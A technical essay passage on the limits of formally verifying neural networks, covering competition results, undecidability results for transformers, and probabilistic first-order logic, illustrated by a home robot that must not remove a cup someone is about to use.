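Over the whole track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This figure does not measure the share of real networks that can be verified, because the people who proposed the questions also chose their difficulty, and some of them removed questions that a simple method could answer. Nearly a third of the questions come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and without that set the share of questions settled falls to 91 per cent.

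The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved every property in its set, though some of these allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet 77 of their 200 properties remained unresolved. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which round most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save computing power. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of their 45 properties.

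Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. One network in the competition sorts tiny photographs into ten classes and gets 83.5 per cent of them right. For 66 per cent, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the network would still give the correct label after a change of 2 brightness steps in every colour value. A network of the same design, trained to withstand 8 steps, got only 57 per cent right, with proofs for 35 per cent. About 5 per cent of 60,000 questions about six such networks were still unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

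### Checking the verifiers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. The competition mostly relies on other tools to expose false claims of this kind. On the vision transformer set, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The set's designers had removed most images for which they could find a counterexample, so a false claim would probably have gone unnoticed. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other sets, which makes the lower figure more credible.

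Rounding is also a problem, as it is for Certigrad. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the software that runs the network rounds them, so an answer very close to the limit can depend on which software is used.

Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle/HOL checked the proof for seL4. This would reduce the need to trust whoever wrote the verifier. Two researchers created vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It received no penalties in the main track.

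### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks. Their attention layers let each position in a text draw on the others, with weights that depend on the text. Fixing every ReLU unit as on or off therefore doesn't make a transformer linear, as it does a plain ReLU network. A text can also, in theory, have any length.

Input length alone can make verification impossible in general. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that accept or reject texts. They proved that even the basic question of whether a given transformer accepts at least one text is undecidable for a class of transformers that theorists often study.

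In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion for a much simpler design, with two attention layers and no information about word order. Their proof uses the fact that such a transformer can count how often each word occurs and compare polynomials in these counts. So for any polynomial equation, one can build a transformer that accepts a text exactly when its word counts solve the equation. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a transformer accepts at least one text would also tell whether the equation has a solution, so no such algorithm exists.

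A transformer on a real computer has a maximum input length and stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that either limit makes the question decidable. With a limit on length, it is still NP-complete at best. With a fixed number of bits but no limit on length, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

Even very small designs are hard in this sense. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers transformers with two attention layers, one head per layer, and a limit on input length. Proving that such a transformer never produces a certain output is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for questions where a "no" answer has easily checked evidence. Comparing two transformers can be harder still. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that, for one simplified kind of attention,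 deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so it needs exponential memory in the worst case.

All of these results concern methods that must always give the right answer. They do not rule out a verifier that may return "unknown", or a proof that a person finds for one particular model. For short inputs, one could in principle check every text, but GPT-2, a 2019 language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, already has about 4 × 10^37 possible inputs of eight tokens.

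In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs by first working out how a model does its task. Their small transformers receive K numbers and name the largest. Running such a model on every possible input would give its exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with K. An argument about how the weights pick out the largest number can cover many inputs at once, but the resulting bound is looser. The team wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to models from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty for larger models is that small errors with no recognisable pattern accumulate through the proof.

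Other researchers prove less about a model, or change the model to make it easier to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a particular task, makes the same decisions as a short reference program. The guarantee holds only for a set of inputs fixed in advance, and the paper does not aim to verify arbitrary language models from end to end.

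*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with the whole of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It tries to certify that the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input text change very slightly, within a given radius. Its error estimates need a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 removed the known errors, but the share of certified cases at one radius fell from 54 to 40 per cent. Only tests, using random sampling and targeted search, support the larger factor, so the certificates are not proofs in the strict sense.

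The region is also hard to interpret. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and most lists near a given one correspond to no token. A guarantee for the region may therefore cover no other text that a user could type. Similarly, the regions in the safeNLP set are boxes drawn around a sentence and its rewordings, and a counterexample can be a point in the box that represents no sentence.

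*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) says that proof-based work on transformers and their circuits is still limited to small models. The results on GPT-2 do not really change this, since they concern tiny neighbourhoods and depend on a safety factor chosen by experiment.

### Why the cup requirement is not a set of images

Nearly all the properties in this field are that a small change to an input does not matter, or that the output stays acceptable while a few sensor values stay within given ranges. Some of the competition's questions also include a model of how a machine moves. For example, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions in a set about the stability of a simulated quadrotor. This model works because six numbers can describe the state of the simulated aircraft.

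The set closest to the home robot is MetaRoom, which covers networks that recognise objects indoors. The property to be proved is that the label stays the same when the camera moves or turns very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved this in 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in 6. In each case, every pixel can vary independently between its lowest and highest values during the movement, so a counterexample may be an image that the camera could never take.

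Nobody can extend such a box of pixel values to represent "a person is about to use the cup". Two photographs of a dark table might differ only in the position of a white cup, which is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Any box that contains both photographs also contains the image made by taking the darker of the two values at every pixel, which shows an empty table. So no box can contain both photographs and only images with a cup, and the requirement also involves a person and an intention.

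The standard format for these questions allows several boxes to be joined, so enough boxes can describe any set of digital images, if necessary with one box per image. But there are about 10^12,947 possible images of MetaRoom's size, and somebody would have to decide which of them belong in the set. A second network could decide, but then the proof would depend on that network being right.

Even an unlimited list would not be enough, because the same image can come from two different situations. Suppose Ana is standing at the kettle with her back to a clean cup. She may be boiling water for tea and about to pick up the cup in a minute, or she may be filling a hot-water bottle. If the camera records the same image in both cases, any set of images either includes it or leaves it out, and is wrong about one of the cases. Video would help when something Ana did earlier reveals her plan, but she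 can still act differently after two identical recordings.

A verifier can still prove local robustness for the photograph of Ana at the kettle. If the network wrongly predicts that nobody is about to use the cup, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Whether the robot meets the owner's requirement depends on how often people who look like Ana in the photograph go on to make tea, which can't be determined from the pixels or the network's weights.

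## What intuitive theories contain and why specifications cannot state them

People make estimates of this kind all the time. Anyone who shares a kitchen with Ana can guess how likely she is to want the clean cup behind her, using an intuitive theory of other minds. Like a scientific theory, an intuitive theory explains what people see in terms of things they cannot see, such as weight, friction and wishes, and it covers situations they have never encountered. An environment assumption for the kitchen would have to state parts of at least two intuitive theories, one about objects and one about people.

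### What people know about objects and minds

Some of this knowledge appears in the first months of life. *On the Nature and Origin of Intuitive Theories* (Ullman, 2015) summarises experiments on what surprises infants and what they prefer. Two-month-olds already expect an object to hold together, to follow a fairly smooth path and not to vanish. They do not expect the same of a pile of sand. Before they can talk, infants also expect others to pursue goals efficiently, given the obstacles, and they prefer those who help to those who hinder.

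Ullman tested how much people can work out about unfamiliar physics from a few seconds of motion. He invented ten worlds in which pucks slide on a flat surface, each with its own hidden masses, friction and forces, and made six five-second scenes for each world. Between 25 and 30 people rated each scene. The heavier a puck was, the more of them rated it as heavy, and their friction ratings also followed the true values. Nobody could see mass or friction directly, so people must have inferred them from how the pucks moved.

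His experiment on intuitive psychology used films of a small and a large agent moving around a few rooms. He stopped the films at various points to make 96 clips, and asked people what the agents in each were trying to do. In one film, the large agent wanders over the objects that might be its goal, then moves down and blocks the small agent's path. In another, it pushes a boulder out of the way, then pushes the small agent up to a flower and lets it rest there.

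Ullman compared people's answers with two models. A cue-based model classified the movements by their visible features. An inverse planning model calculated how likely each movement would be if the agent had a particular goal, then used Bayes' rule to infer the goals from the movements. In this model, a helper is an agent that wants the other agent to get what it wants. Ullman regards the results as strong evidence against the cue-based model. This seems plausible, because a push can help or hinder depending on where the small agent wants to go.

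Most such models deal with very small worlds. According to *Towards a computational model for higher orders of Theory of Mind*, the standard ones use grids where an agent can reach a few objects and an observer predicts which it will choose. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* says the best-known model has succeeded at least where there are few possible desires and beliefs. *What people learn from punishment* takes the method further, with an inverse planning model of how observers judge an authority's response to someone's act. When fitted on any five of six scenarios, the model predicted what observers in the sixth would conclude about how wrong the act was and what the authority's motives were. Still, a person in a kitchen could have far more motives than any of these studies considered.

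Researchers also disagree about how people predict what objects will do. *When it all falls down* argues for a mental physics engine, which applies simplified physical laws to a scene and predicts, for example, that a rolling pen will probably fall off the table but may stop just short. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* describes an older view that people learn separate rules from experience and apply them to similar cases. For example, someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table expects a half-supported plate to fall too. This dispute matters less for verification than for psychology, because an environment assumption has to be true of cups and people whether or not any brain stores it in that form.

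### What a formal version has to express

Taken together, the two theories require a language that can express at least the following.

| What the language must express | Example from the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Objects that persist | The cup is still there when the kettle hides it |
| Kinds | Cups, people, and coats that look like people |
| Relations | The cup is behind Ana, and it belongs to Ben |
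| Causes | The water is hot because Ana switched the kettle on |
| Hidden goals and beliefs | Ana wants tea and thinks her cup is on the table |
| Beliefs about beliefs | Ana leaves a cup alone because she thinks Ben believes it is his |
| Unknown numbers of things | Guests have brought cups that nobody has counted |
| Exceptions | People who boil water usually want a cup, but some are filling a hot-water bottle |
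| Degrees of confidence | Ana will probably, but not certainly, use the clean cup |

The available specification languages can be roughly ranked by how much they can express. The least expressive, used in most network verification, describes only ranges of input values, so a designer cannot use it to mention a cup, a person or an intention.

Propositional logic is enough to forbid each wrong removal if the designer knows every person and cup in advance, but the list of rules grows quickly in richer domains. Russell, in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, compares how many pages the rules of chess take up in different languages:

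- first-order logic: 1 page
- propositional logic: 100,000 pages
- finite automata: 10^38 pages

First-order logic is so much shorter because a single rule can contain variables. For example, a rule can use On(p, c, x, y, t) to mean that piece p of colour c is on square (x, y) at move t, without filling in the values. In propositional logic each combination of values is a separate statement, so six kinds of piece, two colours, 64 squares and 100 moves already give 76,800 statements.

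A finite automaton is even worse, because it needs a separate state for every complete situation. If each of eight cups can be in any of five places, and each of three people intends to use one of the cups or none, the automaton needs about 285 million states, even without representing where the people are.

### Adding probabilities

A Bayesian network adds degrees of confidence. It consists of variables, arrows that usually run from causes to effects, and a table for each variable with its probabilities given its direct causes. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete situation. For the kitchen, a designer might start with these invented numbers:

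- Ana wants tea with probability 0.3.
- If she wants tea, she switches the kettle on with probability 0.9 and is about to use the blue cup with probability 0.8.
- If she does not want tea, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05.

Before looking at the kettle, the robot should think it about 28 per cent likely that Ana is about to use the cup. Seeing that the kettle is on raises the probability that she wants tea from 30 to 79 per cent, and the probability that she is about to use the cup to 65 per cent. The hot-water bottle needs no separate rule, because the 0.1 probability already includes every other reason to boil water.

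Bayesian networks can also represent simple beliefs. *A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children* describes two networks for predicting where someone will look for an object that has moved. In the "copy theorist" network, a person's belief depends only on where the object really is. In the "perspective theorist" network, it also depends on what the person could see. If the robot moves Ana's cup from the table to the dishwasher while her back is turned, the copy theorist network predicts that she will look in the dishwasher, and the perspective theorist network predicts that she will look on the table. Children seem to move from the simpler model to the richer one. A robot with the simpler model would often misjudge what people are about to do.

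Bayesian networks are limited because each has a fixed list of variables. *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, 2014) illustrates this with tug-of-war. People who hear that one team beat another conclude that a member of the winning team is probably strong, and they are more confident if the teams had two members each than if they had eight. They become less confident if they learn that the losing team wasn't trying. People can reason this way about new players and teams of any size, but a network built for four players has no variable for a fifth. In the kitchen, each new guest or cup would require a new network.

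These networks also cannot express general laws. Ullman points out that children could find the right network for one disease after another, but none of those networks would contain the statement that diseases cause symptoms. Similarly, networks for Ana, Ben and each of their guests would be consistent with the law that people act on what they want and believe, but none would contain that law.

First-order logic can state such laws, even when the number of objects is unknown. If one camera reports a white cup on the table and another reports a white cup by the sink, first-order logic allows for either one cup or two. Beliefs are harder to express because plain first-order logic relates objects to each other, so a designer has to treat the content of a belief as another kind of object. Exceptions are the main problem. The rule "whoever boils water is about to use a cup" is false as soon as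 one person boils water to fill a hot-water bottle, so no proof can safely rely on it.

Probabilistic first-order logic, which extends first-order logic with formulas about probabilities, is the first of these languages in which a designer can write the owner's whole request as one formula for all persons and cups, with AboutToUse(p, c) as one of its relations. A proof also needs the environment assumption φ, which must specify how likely people are to do various things. A probabilistic program can express this as a process with random choices, in which Ana wants something, has beliefs about where the cups are, makes a plan and acts on it. Conditioning the program on what the robot saw then gives probabilities for what she wants. A function that simulates Ana can call one that simulates Ben, so the program can also represent beliefs about beliefs. Goodman and colleagues propose that human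 concepts are random functions of this kind. Programs are not simply a stronger language than probabilistic logic, and for the cup it would be natural to use both, with a program for φ and a formula for ψ.

### A missing language or a missing theory

A designer may be unable to write a specification because the language is too weak. Ranges of pixel values, for example, cannot distinguish two situations that produce the same image, even if the intentions in them differ. In other cases the language is strong enough, but nobody has written down the theory.

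The formula about cups lacks only the theory, meaning the other statements that give the name AboutToUse all its meaning. The designer has to supply these. If they don't connect AboutToUse to kettles, glances and habits, they don't provide the premises a proof needs. The formula is easy to prove if they imply that nobody is ever about to use anything, but that proof is worthless.

It is hard to say how much is missing. Arbital's *Learning and logic* suggests that, with enough work, a logical expression could probably define a reasonable stand-in for what people want. The difficulty is "merely" that this definition is "hopelessly complex". In 2015, Ullman compared the study of infants' knowledge to astronomy before Newton, because both had many careful observations and general principles but no formal theory to unite them. When he modelled physical and psychological reasoning together, he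 used a one-dimensional world he called Lineland, where circles move along a line.

Even there, people disagreed about what they saw. Across 12 scenarios, 30 people never judged a circle to be a person, while seven judged at least one circle to be animate in ten of them. Anyone who formalises the intuitive theory of minds therefore has to decide whose intuitions to follow in unclear cases.

### Modelling the surroundings

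Seshia and colleagues describe the same two problems in engineering terms. In a later version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, they say the designer of a self-driving car may not know how many or which agents will be around it, let alone what they intend. Modelling the sensors is also a major challenge, since they are the car's only source of information about its surroundings.

They recommend probabilistic models over models in which other drivers may do anything. But probabilities learned from data are only estimates, so a proof should hold for every value that is plausible given the data. For example, suppose people who are about to use a cup give no visible sign of it 1 time in 500, and the robot removes the cup in half of those cases. If it makes no other mistakes, it just meets the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the true figure is 1 in 250, it removes twice as many cups as the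 limit allows. Someone would have to watch thousands of occasions, with people who behave as the robot's owners will, to tell these two figures apart.

For a recognition module to be correct in the classical sense, each kind of road user needs a formal definition. Seshia and colleagues call writing such definitions extremely difficult, if not impossible. In the 2017 version they say the same of any task that involves a form of the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a human. Machine learning often uses labelled data in place of a definition, but a finite set of labels does not determine what is correct for other inputs.

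Without a definition, it is also harder to prove things about a system part by part. One might prove that the robot's planner never removes a cup someone is about to use, as long as the recognition module reports this correctly. A guarantee about the whole robot would also require a proof that the module's reports are correct, but nobody can state formally what "correct" means here. Seshia and colleagues therefore call for ways to combine proofs without a complete specification of every part.

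Seshia and colleagues also propose tools that work backwards to find assumptions under which the system is safe and that the system can check while it runs. If an assumption fails, the system can switch to a simpler, verified backup. This has worked in simple cases. For the home robot, one such assumption might be that nobody is in the kitchen, which it can check before it touches a cup. It has no similar way to check that nobody will come back for the cup in the next five minutes.

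### Letting a trained network define the words

Another way to supply the missing theory is to train it. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider the requirement that a car slow down when a stop sign comes into view. Describing every possible stop sign in terms of pixels is probably hopeless, and they note that anyone who could do it would not need machine learning. Instead they train a second network to recognise stop signs and use it inside the specification:

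if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Here x is the camera image, f is the network that drives the car, and g is the specification network. A verifier that handles one network can also handle this formula by treating f and g as one larger network. Xie and colleagues added this to Marabou, an existing verifier, without major changes to its core.

They ran 2,200 checks on networks that read handwritten digits or traffic signs. One property was that whenever g classifies an image as a particular kind of sign, f does too. The tool proved this for all the traffic-sign networks, perhaps because the images were only 16 by 16 pixels. It found counterexamples in all the remaining checks except one, which ran out of time. The networks had at most three hidden layers of 35 units each and had not been trained to satisfy the properties.

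For the home robot, g would answer whether someone is about to use the cup, and the theorem would be that the robot never removes a cup when g says yes. What the owner gets from this is easy to calculate. The robot can still remove a cup whenever g wrongly says no, so the theorem guarantees only that

P(robot removes the cup | someone is about to use it) ≤ P(g says no | someone is about to use it).

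If g misses 2 per cent of these occasions, the theorem guarantees only an error rate of at most 2 per cent, twenty times the owner's limit. Showing by tests that g misses at most 1 in 1,000 would take as many occasions as testing the robot directly. If neither network recognises that the person waiting for the kettle wants the cup, the robot will take it even though the theorem is true.

Xie and colleagues recognize that their method depends on g. They advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different design, so that the two networks are less likely to share mistakes. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply reference networks. The method looks most useful in that case, because one carefully tested g could serve for many makes of robot. That g would still have to be small enough for a verifier to handle, and a single image would not always be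 enough to distinguish tea from a hot-water bottle.

A similar network can define which images count as realistic, so that the verifier excludes counterexamples that look like noise. Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, usually badly if the image is unlike those it was trained on. The guarantee then also depends on the autoencoder.

### The case against writing it down

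The best-known attempt to write down everyday knowledge is Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Over the following decades, its staff entered millions of facts and rules by hand. Cyc found some commercial uses but never became the common-sense foundation for AI that Lenat had hoped for. The theory its staff were trying to write down turned out to be enormous. The weakness of propositional languages cannot explain this shortfall, because Cyc's language extends first-order logic.

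The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that such projects fail in principle. In his view, everyday understanding rests on bodily skills and shared practices rather than a stock of facts. A rule about when people want cups holds only in normal circumstances, and defining "normal" requires more rules with the same weakness.

This argument is stronger against a machine meant to understand kitchens than against a specification. A specification only has to be right about how often people do certain things, and a probability can cover exceptions that nobody has listed. But somebody still has to choose the variables, and Dreyfus's point applies to that choice. If the household starts a month of fasting, the kettle goes on before dawn and stays off at lunchtime, and a model with no variable for fasting will be wrong at both times.

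*Learning and logic* objects instead that logic is often a terrible form for a system to reason in. For example, someone who learns a few facts about the order of X, Y and Z does better to picture them on a line than to store every inequality. According to Arbital, systems that rely on hand-coded logical rules will probably lose out to systems that learn their own representations. That seems right, but it concerns how the robot reasons, and the owner can still state the requirement in logic.

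Large language models are a better reason to doubt that anyone needs to write the theory by hand. They have learned much everyday knowledge from text, and a current model can easily explain why someone waiting for a kettle might mind losing the clean cup behind her. But as a specification network, such a model has the same problem as g and is far too large for present verifiers. It may be more useful for drafting the missing theory in a formal language, so that people can read the draft and test it against what households do.

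Finally, many useful guarantees need no theory of minds, such as the rule that a car keep its distance from every object. Seshia and colleagues expect that in many if not most cases it is easier to specify the whole system than its learned parts. The robot's owner could accept a similarly crude rule that the robot stay still while a heat sensor registers anything warm in the kitchen. The sensor will sometimes mistake a cat or a hot kettle for a person, but the only harm is that the robot clears fewer tables. This rule would protect Ana's cup while she waits for the water to boil, but not if she put the cup out and went to answer the door before switching the kettle on.

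## First-order logic with probabilities

The owner allows one wrong removal in a thousand, so a formal version of the request must include a number. Logicians have attached numbers to formulas in more than one way.

Rudolf Carnap was the first to try to define probabilities on the sentences of a formal language, but his language had no "for all" or "there exists". Haim Gaifman removed this restriction in *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964). In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), Gaifman and Snir define a probability as a function that assigns a number to every sentence and meets four conditions. Equivalent sentences get the same number. A sentence that is true in every possible situation gets 1. If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. The last condition covers "there exists"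 by requiring, for example, that the probability that some cup is cracked be the limit, as k grows, of the probability that at least one of the first k cups is cracked.

Gaifman's P assigns probabilities to sentences that do not themselves mention probabilities. The owner's request mentions one, so its language needs a symbol for probability.

### A random bird and Tweety

Joseph Halpern's *An analysis of first-order logics of probability* (1990) distinguishes two meanings of a probability statement. "A randomly chosen bird flies with probability above 0.9" is a statistic about a population, while "Tweety flies with probability above 0.9" expresses a degree of belief about a particular bird.

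For statistics, Halpern puts the probability on the domain, which is the set of objects that the language describes. A model then consists of the objects, their properties and relations, and a probability for each object, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The term w_x(F(x)) stands for the total probability of the objects that have property F. With ∧ for "and", the statement about birds is

w_x(Bird(x) ∧ Flies(x)) > 0.9 · w_x(Bird(x)).

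If a cupboard holds eight cups, each equally likely to be drawn, and six are clean, then w_x(Clean(x)) is 0.75. A term with two variables describes two independent draws, so w_x,y(Clean(x) ∧ Clean(y)) is 0.75², or about 0.56.

This domain logic cannot express uncertainty about whether Tweety flies. Flies(Tweety) contains no variable for the random draw to fill, so its probability is 1 if Tweety flies and 0 otherwise.

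To represent beliefs, Halpern assigns probabilities to possible worlds. All the worlds contain the same objects, but an object can have different properties in different worlds. The term w(F) is the total probability of the worlds in which F is true. If Tweety flies in worlds with a total probability of 0.95, then w(Flies(Tweety)) = 0.95.

The worlds logic has trouble expressing statistics, as Fahiem Bacchus pointed out in *Probability Distributions over Possible Worlds*. Giving "all birds fly" a probability above 0.9 does not express the statistic about birds, because if every world contains a penguin, the sentence is true in none of them and its probability is 0. Giving each individual bird a probability above 0.9 of flying also fails once we know that a particular bird is a penguin. Belle (2023), in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, describes the same problem with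 the rule that friends of smokers smoke. He adds that most systems that combine logic with learning read such rules as statements about worlds, even when the people who wrote them had statistics in mind.

Halpern showed that one language can contain both kinds of probability. With the domain logic, a designer can also specify whether the owner's limit is an average over all homes or applies to each home. Let Occasion(o) mean that o is an occasion on which someone is about to use a cup, and Loss(o) that the robot removes the cup on that occasion. The average over all homes is

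w_o(Occasion(o) ∧ Loss(o)) ≤ 0.001 · w_o(Occasion(o)).

For a limit in each home, the designer adds "for all homes h" at the front and "o happens in h" inside both terms.

### The cup requirement as a formula

For the particular people and cups in one kitchen, the worlds logic is the natural choice. The requirement becomes

∀x ∀y w(Removes(r, y) ∧ AboutToUse(x, y)) ≤ 0.001 · w(AboutToUse(x, y)).

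The symbol ∀ means "for all", and r stands for the robot. The formula means that, for every x and y, the probability that x is about to use y and the robot removes y is at most one thousandth of the probability that x is about to use y.

This is the conditional probability from the start, with the denominator multiplied out. The fraction would be undefined for an x that is never about to use y, such as a teapot, because its denominator would be zero. In the multiplied version, both sides are zero in that case, so the requirement holds.

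For one person and one cup, four groups of worlds determine whether the formula is true. The probabilities below are invented, except for the 0.275 probability that Ana is about to use the blue cup, which comes from the earlier kettle example.

| Ana is about to use the blue cup | The robot removes it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.0002 |
| Yes | No | 0.2748 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 |
| No | No | 0.625 |

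The left side of the formula is 0.0002. The right side is a thousandth of 0.275, or 0.000275, so the robot meets the requirement for this pair. The robot must also meet it for every other pair.

AboutToUse(x, y) still has no definition. It has to mean that x would pick up y if the robot left y alone, which requires a theory of what people do in situations that never happen. It cannot simply mean that x will pick up y within the next five minutes. In any world where the robot has put the cup in the dishwasher, Ana does not pick it up, so by that definition she was never about to use it. The left side of the formula is then zero, and a robot that takes every cup it sees satisfies the formula.

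The formula also doesn't specify whose probabilities w refers to. A badly mistaken robot can satisfy the formula if they are its own beliefs, but if they describe how people really behave, somebody has to find them out. Every world also contains the same objects, so a cup that a guest might bring has to exist in all of them, with an extra property such as Present(y) to mark the worlds where it is in the kitchen.

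### Why probability makes proof harder

Proving the requirement from an environment assumption φ means showing that "if φ, then the requirement" is valid, or true in every model. First-order validity is undecidable, but a computer can still list all the valid formulas by going through all possible proofs. Martín Abadi and Halpern showed that a computer cannot do this for either logic of probability, except in very restricted cases.

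| Probability on | Symbols available | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Properties only, without equality | Decidable |
| Objects | One two-place relation | Π²₁-complete |
| Objects | Equality only | At least as hard as second-order arithmetic |
| Worlds | One property | Π²₁-complete |
| Worlds | Equality and one name | At least as hard as second-order arithmetic |
| Either | Any, with a bound on the number of objects | Decidable |

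Second-order arithmetic is the set of true statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, and no computer can list them all. A Π²₁-complete problem is harder still. It is as hard as recognising the true statements that begin "for every collection of sets of whole numbers" and continue in second-order arithmetic. If a model may have only countably many objects and worlds, the two Π²₁ entries drop to the level of second-order arithmetic, which is still too hard for any computer.

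Properties alone are harmless in the domain logic because they sort objects into a limited number of kinds. Three properties give eight kinds, and a formula can do little more than compare the total probabilities of these kinds. In the worlds logic, even one property causes trouble because it behaves like a relation between an object and a world. Whether a cup is clean, for example, depends on both the cup and the world.

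Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2014), in *Monodic Fragments of Probabilistic First-order Logic*, give a proof that shows particularly clearly what probability adds. Translated to the kitchen, it uses three conditions:

- There is a positive probability that Ana will pick up the blue cup next.
- For every object, the probability that she will pick it up next is at least as high as for the blue cup.
- She never picks up two objects at once.

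The probabilities of the different objects add up to at most 1, so if the probability for the blue cup is 0.05, there can be at most 20 objects. The conditions hold only if the domain is finite, although they do not contain 0.05 or any other number. A first-order statement cannot require the domain to be finite without also setting a maximum size. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no computer can list the first-order statements that are true in all finite domains. A computer that could list the valid formulas of the worlds logic with equality could list these statements too, by picking out the formulas which say that the three conditions imply a first-order statement.

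Other formulas define the whole numbers. They can require that the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on all occur, and use these to represent 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the language also has variables for real numbers, a statement about all sets of whole numbers can be written as a statement about all real numbers. This is possible because a number between 0 and 1 has infinitely many binary digits, and each digit can record whether one whole number belongs to the set.

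*On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (Speranski and Grefenshtein, 2026) shows that these logics remain exactly as undecidable without addition or multiplication of probabilities. This holds even when a formula may only state that two probabilities are equal or that a probability is at most some real number, and the probability symbol applies only to formulas without "for all" or "there exists". Removing the variables for real numbers lowers the difficulty, but a computer still cannot list the valid formulas.

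A bound on the number of objects restores decidability because the question then concerns only finitely many real numbers. With three people and eight cups, there are 24 statements about who is about to use which cup and eight about which cups the robot removes, so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, kinds of world. Each has an unknown probability. "For all cups" becomes a list of eight cases, and answering the question only involves adding, multiplying and comparing these 4.3 billion unknowns. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every question of this type about real numbers. No algorithm can do so for whole numbers, but a bounded domain has too few objects for the trick with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

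People own far fewer than a million cups, so a designer can safely assume an upper limit on the number of cups. In practice, the number of possible worlds is a much greater obstacle than undecidability, since going from eight cups to nine multiplies how many there are by 16.

### What a prover can still do

Abadi and Halpern's results rule out a proof system that proves every valid formula and whose proofs a computer can check, but they still allow a sound system that proves many of these formulas. Higher-order logic, which the seL4 team used, also has no complete proof system under its standard interpretation.

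One sound rule of the worlds logic is

w(F ∧ G) + w(F ∧ not G) = w(F).

If F is "Ana is about to use the blue cup" and G is "the robot removes it", the rule turns the cup requirement into an equivalent one: the probability that Ana is about to use the cup and the robot leaves it must be at least 0.999 times the probability that she is about to use it. Halpern gave complete systems of such rules for the cases where completeness is possible.

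Ordinary proofs without probabilities are useful as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains a theorem that Patrick Suppes first proved about valid arguments with uncertain premises. The probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that the premises are false. Suppose an ordinary proof derives "the robot leaves the cup" from ten premises about the camera, the planner and Ana. If each premise fails on at most 1 in 10,000 of the occasions when she is about to use the cup, the robot removes it on at most 1 in 1,000 of those occasions. The failures need not be independent. This seems the most practical way to get the owner's number, although somebody still has to establish the ten failure rates.

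A designer can also restrict the language. Jung and colleagues study formulas they call monodic, which contain no variables for real numbers and in which each comparison of probabilities depends on at most one unspecified object. They give a complete proof system for these formulas, so a computer can list the valid ones. If the part without probabilities also belongs to one of several decidable fragments of first-order logic, the resulting probabilistic logic is decidable.

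Their algorithm sorts objects into types by which parts of the formula are true of them, and describes a world by the types that occur in it. A given formula allows only finitely many such descriptions. The algorithm tries the possible combinations and checks whether some assignment of probabilities to them satisfies the formula. For one well-known decidable fragment, this can take doubly exponential time. The language cannot include equality, because with equality a formula could again force the domain to be finite.

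The cup formula is not monodic, because its comparison depends on both a person and a cup. Moving the person inside w, with ∃x for "there exists an x", makes it monodic:

∀y w(Removes(r, y) ∧ ∃x AboutToUse(x, y)) ≤ 0.001 · w(∃x AboutToUse(x, y)).

The limit now applies to each cup, regardless of who is about to use it. Suppose that Ana is about to use the blue cup 990 times and Ben ten times. If the robot takes the cup once, from Ben, it meets the new requirement, but Ben's failure rate is one in ten, a hundred times what the original formula allows. The designer could add a similar formula that limits the failures for each person over all cups. This would protect Ben unless he used other cups so often that this one failure still fell within his limit. Together, the two formulas are weaker than what the owner asked for, but many owners would probably accept them to make the question decidable.

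Laskey (2009), in *Axiomatic First-Order Probability*, notes that a logic that assigns a real-valued probability to every first-order sentence has no complete proof theory. She keeps the language but lets probabilities come from any number system that obeys the same first-order laws as the real numbers, including systems with infinitely small quantities. Whatever follows from her axioms is also true of ordinary probabilities, but some facts about ordinary probabilities no longer follow, because they fail in at least one of the other number systems.

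### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

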